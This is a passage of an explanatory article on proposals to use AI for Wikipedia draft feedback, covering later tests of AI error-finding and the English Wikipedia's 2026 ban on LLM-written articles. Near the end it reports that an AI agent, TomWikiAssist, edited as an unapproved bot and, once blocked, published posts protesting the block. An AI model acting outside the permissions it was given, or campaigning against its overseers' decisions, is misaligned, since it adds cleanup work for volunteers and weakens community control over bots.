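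A tool that was wrong only 5 percent of the time might still be worth having if its mistakes were minor and the other authors learned from it exactly which sources to replace. The advice on the Cox draft fell far short of that standard. One answer is too few to estimate an error rate, but this one was wrong about what counts as evidence of notability, which often decides whether a biography is accepted, so the editors were right not to want newcomers to see it.

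That doesn't mean every such tool would fail. Wales had used a general chatbot, apparently without giving it the relevant policies. A commenter on Slashdot's summary, allo, suggested putting all the policy documents into the prompt or letting the model look them up. That would probably reduce the confusion between rules. Newer models also hallucinate less, as Wales conceded in the interview that TechCentral.ie carried. But the policies would not include a particular reviewer's reasons for declining a draft.

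### Could a reviewer check each note?

An obvious safeguard is for the reviewer to read the note before AFCH posts it. The reviewer already knows why they are declining the draft, so they should quickly notice if the note gives the wrong reason. Checking a suggested source would take longer, because they would have to find it and see whether it was independent.

A Lemmy user called Venia Silente objected that a reviewer would then have two things to review instead of one. That is true, and it matters because reviewers now use templates, which take almost no time to pick. If checking an AI note took two minutes, doing so for 168 drafts a day would add more than five and a half hours of volunteer work. Writing each note by hand, at ten minutes apiece, would take 28 hours, so Wales was right that volunteers could hardly do this for everyone.

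Reviewers could only get that time back later, through fewer hopeless resubmissions. If a full review takes ten minutes, checking 100 notes takes as much time as 20 reviews, so the notes would have to prevent at least 20 resubmissions to make up for it. That might be possible for drafts like the one on Cox, which kept coming back. It is less likely for authors who would have given up after the first decline, and better advice might encourage some of them to try again. That would be good for Wikipedia if their drafts improved, but it would not shorten the queue.

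Reviewers might also stop checking properly. With thousands of drafts waiting, they could be tempted to approve a well-written note after only a glance. Wales missed the mistakes even though he had more time.

A narrower tool would be easier to check. The reviewer could still choose the reason for declining a draft, and the model could point out which citations seemed to cause the problem, for instance by marking four of the seven as press releases. The reviewer could confirm that in a few seconds. This would also be closer to Wales's later experiment with comparing an entry and its sources. The advice would be less complete than he had in mind, but a newcomer who knew that four sources did not count would already be better off than the Cox draft's author.

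### Did editors reject the idea?

Editors made no formal decision on Wales's proposal, although Slashdot reported in its headline that they had rejected it. The editors 404 Media quoted did dislike it. Editors on the English Wikipedia usually settle a rule through a request for comment (RfC), a formal discussion described in The Signpost (2026), and Wales had not started one. He had written on his own talk page that he was "wondering if we might start to think about" improving a tool, and people who happened to read that page told him what was wrong with his example.

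On Lemmy, a user called FaceDeer defended Wales's idea, arguing that he had found a part of Wikipedia that worked badly and thought of a way to improve it, rather than pushing AI for its own sake. Another user, Brucethemoose, agreed that some kind of LLM-written supplement could be useful, but thought this one was a poor example because a general-purpose model lacked context that readers would assume it had.

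Wikipedia's editors were also discussing AfC's messages that summer. A thread called "Declined vs rejected at AfC" opened on one of the village pumps on 26 July and had 58 signed comments when it closed on 2 August, according to The Signpost (2025). In it, editors discussed whether reviewers could find better ways to answer people who had written a draft in good faith and should try again.

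## What have later tests and rules shown about AI in editing?

In July 2025, Wales and the editors who criticized ChatGPT's feedback were judging a single answer. Over the following year, editors, researchers and the Foundation tried AI on larger samples, though mostly for tasks other than explaining declined drafts. It was useful for finding errors, although people confirmed only about half of what it flagged in one test and about two-thirds in another. It did much worse at writing articles, and in March 2026 editors banned using it for that, with two exceptions.

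### GPT-5 and the featured articles

Tilman Bayer has edited Wikipedia since 2003 and has spent much of that time fixing errors. In *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*, Bayer (2025) describes how he asked ChatGPT to find an error in the featured article on Wikipedia's main page every day for a month from 5 October. About one article in 1,000 is featured, which is the highest rating editors award and follows a review for accuracy, neutrality, completeness and style.

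Bayer used the "Extended Thinking" version of GPT-5, which reasons at length and consults web pages before it answers. Bayer always gave it the prompt "Find at least one error in this Wikipedia page", with a link, then checked each suggestion against the sources, often after reading up on the subject.

ChatGPT flagged 56 possible errors in 31 articles. Bayer confirmed 38 of them (68 percent), disagreed with 13 and could not settle four. The remaining suggestion was factually correct but did not identify a mistake in the article. Of the 31 articles, 28 had at least one confirmed error.

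Some of these errors had survived for years. The article on 70 Pine Street, a New York skyscraper, gave 67 stories in the text but 70 floors in the summary box, apparently because of vandalism in 2020. A single try on the German Wikipedia found two figures that had been wrong by a factor of 1,000 for more than 11 years.

Several of the false alarms came from misread page formatting, such as a price conversion that ChatGPT reported as blank although it displayed normally. In another, ChatGPT reported that a cited news story did not support the sales figure for the video game *Terraria*. The story was mainly about another game, but it included the figure. This error is more worrying for anyone who wants AI to compare articles with their sources, as Wales did in his own experiment, because an editor who trusted the answer would have removed a good citation.

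The 68 percent figure also depends on one person's judgment. Another editor, Wehwalt, disputed one of the confirmed errors. The article on the British fourpence said that the fourpence and threepence "could not co-exist", and ChatGPT had flagged this because both had circulated for ten years. Wehwalt took the phrase to mean that two coins of the same size could not last side by side, and pointed out that Bayer's correction had added a doubt that was not in the source. If Wehwalt is right, the AI check made the article slightly worse. If that case were not counted as an error, the count would be 37 of 56, or 66 percent.

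Hog Farm, an editor who writes about subjects where the best sources are printed books, thought the method had strong potential for finding contradictions within an article. For other errors, Hog Farm did not trust a model that relies on whatever is online.

Editors also objected to the headline. Main page selection favors variety and recently promoted articles, so the 90 percent figure may not hold for all 6,800 or so featured articles. The prompt also pushed the model to report something, and the test could not measure how many errors it missed. The 68 percent figure matters more, though, to an editor deciding whether to use such a tool. Bayer had to investigate three suggestions for every two real errors, which seems worth the effort on articles that other people had already reviewed closely.

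### Contradictions between articles

In 2023 Wales proposed having a model compare pairs of Wikipedia articles and list the contradictions. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea at Stanford in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*. Their program, CLAIRE, takes a short factual statement from an article and searches the rest of Wikipedia for relevant passages. An LLM then checks whether any of them contradicts the statement. CLAIRE can search again based on what it finds, explain technical terms and distinguish people with similar names. It gives each statement a score from 0 to 1 so editors can start with the most suspicious statements.

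One contradiction concerned when François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the French title of Duke of Châtellerault. He received it in 1515, but a table on another Wikipedia page dated it to 1492, the year he was born. A reader would notice the contradiction only by comparing the two pages.

The researchers ran CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen statements from the English Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of those as real contradictions. From this the researchers estimated that at least 3.3 percent of Wikipedia's facts contradict another fact on the site, with a margin of error of 1.7 points. The estimate is a minimum because CLAIRE may have missed some contradictions.

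Only 52 percent of CLAIRE's flags were right. It wrongly flagged just 21 of the other 677 statements, or about 3 percent, but real contradictions were about as rare, so there were nearly as many false flags as correct ones. This would be a problem for any tool that "runs constantly over Wikipedia", as Wales imagined. The researchers' lowest estimate for the whole English edition is 37.6 million contradicted facts. If false alarms were as common as in the sample, a full search would produce about 72 million flags, and checking them at one minute each would take 1.2 million hours. Editors would have to limit the search to important articles or to the statements with the highest scores.

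CLAIRE's scores are only a rough guide. On a harder set of statements, it reached 75.1 percent on a standard measure of ranking, which means it would score a contradicted statement higher than a consistent one about three times out of four, compared with half the time for guessing.

Eight experienced editors also tried CLAIRE as a browser extension. Each spent 30 minutes looking for inconsistencies in one article with CLAIRE and 30 minutes on another article without it, using any search engine or chatbot. They found 64.7 percent more inconsistencies with CLAIRE. The researchers had chosen articles they knew contained several inconsistencies, so the gain would probably be smaller on an ordinary page. Still, this is the best support so far for Wales's 2023 proposal, because the editors could already use chatbots when they worked without CLAIRE.

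### Advice for newcomers before a reviewer sees their work

The Wikimedia Foundation has tested a narrower kind of help for newcomers, called Tone Check. A model looks for promotional language while someone is editing, and the software prompts the writer to reconsider any it finds. According to the Foundation's *Product Analytics*, 56 percent of the edits in which newer volunteers added content to the English Wikipedia contained such language. Other editors reverted 22 percent of those edits.

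The Wikimedia Foundation's *Report on Tone Check leading indicators* (2025) covers two weeks of a randomized test on the French, Japanese and Portuguese Wikipedias that September. The Tone Check prompt appeared in 125 of 1,377 published edits that added content. Editors reverted these 125 edits 19 percent less often on mobile and about 5 percent less often on desktop than similar edits in the group that got no prompts. The prompt did not seem to deter many people, since they completed 66.7 percent of such edits with it and 68.3 percent without it.

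In 57 percent of the published edits where the prompt appeared, the writer dismissed at least one prompt. When writers revised the text, reverts fell by almost half, but people who take advice are probably more careful to begin with. These were early figures, and the Wikimedia Foundation wanted more data before calling most of them statistically significant. It has since turned the feature on by default at its partner wikis.

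Tone Check is safer than the notes Wales had in mind because it deals with only one rule and points to words the writer can see. A newcomer can ignore a bad prompt about the word "renowned" but will find it much harder to recognize bad advice about notability.

Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) has evidence on broader feedback. Wiki Education is a nonprofit whose programs, many of them in university courses, bring in about 19 percent of the English Wikipedia's new active editors. In fall 2025 it asked students in seven classes to fill in an anonymous survey whenever they used AI for their Wikipedia work. In 87 percent of the 102 responses, students called AI helpful. Some students had pasted in their draft and the checklist of requirements and asked the AI to evaluate the draft against the checklist.

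That is very close to what Wales suggested, except that the students supplied the requirements, which Wales apparently had not. Wiki Education measured whether students liked the feedback, as Wales had liked the answer on the Cox draft, but not whether it was correct. The survey shows that newcomers want this kind of help, but not how often it would mislead them.

### What happened when AI wrote the articles

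Wiki Education has much stronger evidence about using AI to write articles. It ran all 3,078 new articles that its programs had produced since 2022 through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged 178, and none of those were from before ChatGPT's release. About half of Wiki Education's staff then spent a month in summer 2025 checking the flagged articles.

Wiki Education's staff expected to find invented sources, but only 7 percent of the flagged articles had any. More than two-thirds failed verification, meaning they cited real, relevant sources for claims those sources did not contain. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem. The staff spent far more time cleaning up the articles than the students had probably spent making them.

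Wales usually illustrates the problem with made-up books and albums. Those are comparatively easy to catch, because an editor can look up an ISBN and find nothing. When the citation is to a real book that doesn't contain the claim, somebody has to read the relevant pages to find out.

Wiki Education gave no comparable figure for the articles that Pangram did not flag, and students also misread sources when they don't use AI. Even so, careful human writers seem very unlikely to get nearly every citation in an article wrong. Many of the articles also came from older models. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), a July update, still treated verifiability as a central concern. It recommended AI for research and for feedback on human-written text, but not for drafting.

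A small randomized trial found less harm, but also little benefit. *Proposed tagging system for AI involvement* (Bayer, 2026) summarizes the trial, in which 36 audiology students in Brazil edited Wikipedia, half of them with help from ChatGPT. Expert reviewers who did not know which group had produced each text scored the language higher in the ChatGPT group, but found no significant difference in content or references. The researchers excluded the six texts that deviated most from their group, which may have hidden the worst failures.

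Polished writing can make errors harder to notice. *LLMs and NPOV, 20 years of user blocks, Esperanto and Volapük Wikipedias* (Bayer and Bri, 2026) describes another study in which participants judged AI edits more neutral and more fluent than human ones. Wiki Education found that most of the text it removed had looked acceptable at first glance.

### From a deletion rule to a near-total ban

Editors tightened the rules in stages. In August 2025, weeks after the dispute over draft feedback, they let administrators delete obviously machine-generated, unreviewed articles without the usual seven-day discussion. heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* gives the example of a page that still contains a chatbot's reply to its user, such as "Here is your article about…", which shows that the person who posted it had not read the text.

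On 24 November, editors adopted a guideline that LLMs should not generate new articles from scratch (Willison, 2025). The guideline did not cover AI-written paragraphs in existing articles. Many editors saw it as a placeholder, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026).

The replacement came out of a request for comment that closed on 20 March 2026. Chaotic Enby, who had argued for volunteer-written summaries the year before, proposed it. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using LLMs "to generate or rewrite article content", except to suggest changes to an editor's own writing or to translate. A person must review the suggested changes, and the LLM may not add content of its own. Within a week, editors had narrowed the permitted changes from "refinements" to "basic copyedits", the wording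 in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). Translators must know the source language well enough to check the result, which is a sensible condition because 404 Media has reported on translations that introduced hallucinations into articles.

Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI-generated articles* gives the vote as 40 to 2 in favor, while an editor commenting on Bayer's 2026 article put it at 45 to 2. In *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*, Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues (2026) report Chaotic Enby as saying that an earlier guideline had seemed unlikely to last because editors were divided, but that cautious optimism about AI was turning to worry.

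One reason for the worry was TomWikiAssist, an AI agent that wrote several articles and edited others in early March. Editors blocked it indefinitely as an unapproved bot. Particle.news' *Wikipedia Blocks AI Agent as Editors Enforce New Ban on LLM-Written Text* adds that the agent then published blog posts protesting the block, and that its operator, a technology executive, said he might have suggested the topic. Wales's condition for AI bots is community approval, which TomWikiAssist did not have. The case shows how quickly an unapproved bot can make work for volunteers, but not how an approved bot with a narrow task would behave.

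The ban is hard to enforce because some people naturally write like an LLM, and under the guideline, editors should not seek sanctions based on style alone. Another guideline lets editors revert a series of edits without reviewing each one if the person who made them has a history of AI use. The rules cover only the English edition. The Spanish Wikipedia is stricter and bars the use of AI to create or expand articles, with none of the English edition's exceptions, according to Particle.news' *English Wikipedia bans AI-written article text with narrow exceptions*.

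### Would the 2026 rule allow notes like the ones Wales suggested?

As worded, the rule allows an LLM to write a note explaining why a reviewer declined a draft, because the rule covers article content and the note is a message to the draft's author. The copyediting exception allows something similar, since it lets an LLM suggest changes to a writer, who then decides what to do with them.

Other rules could still restrict AI-written decline notes. Wiki Education wrote in January 2026 that the English Wikipedia prohibits generative AI in talk page discussions. A decline note is not really part of a discussion, especially if a reviewer has checked it, but editors would have to decide whether they agree. If the note included a sample paragraph and the author pasted it into the draft, the draft would contain the kind of LLM-written text that the March rule is meant to keep out of articles.

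Editors disagree about what the vote shows about their wider attitude to AI. In the comments on Bayer's 2026 article, one editor saw it as another in a long series of noes. Alaexis replied that supporting the rule was "emphatically not the same" as thinking AI is bad. Barkeep49, an influential editor who supports the ban, told Adair that LLMs are still recognized as useful under it. So a proposal for AI-written notes might succeed, but its supporters would need much better evidence than Wales had.

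### Is the answer from July 2025 out of date?

The ChatGPT feedback Wales posted is outdated as a guide to how often a current model would make the same mistakes. He posted it before OpenAI released GPT-5, the model Bayer tested, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2.

Newer models can still guess when they lack the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often this happens and calls it the "hallucination rate".

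The firm's rate is the share of questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. A rate of 50 percent therefore would not mean that half of the model's answers are false. If a model answered 70 of 100 questions correctly, a 50 percent rate would mean that it gave wrong answers to 15 of the other 30 and declined to answer 15. At 10 percent, it would give 3 wrong answers and decline to answer 27.

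The test also consists of factual questions, whereas writing a note on a declined draft mostly requires the model to read a text and apply rules to it. How often a model guesses on the test may not predict how well it applies the notability rule when the draft and the policies are in the prompt. The rate matters more if the model also recommends new sources, because it should tell the author when it can't find a suitable one.
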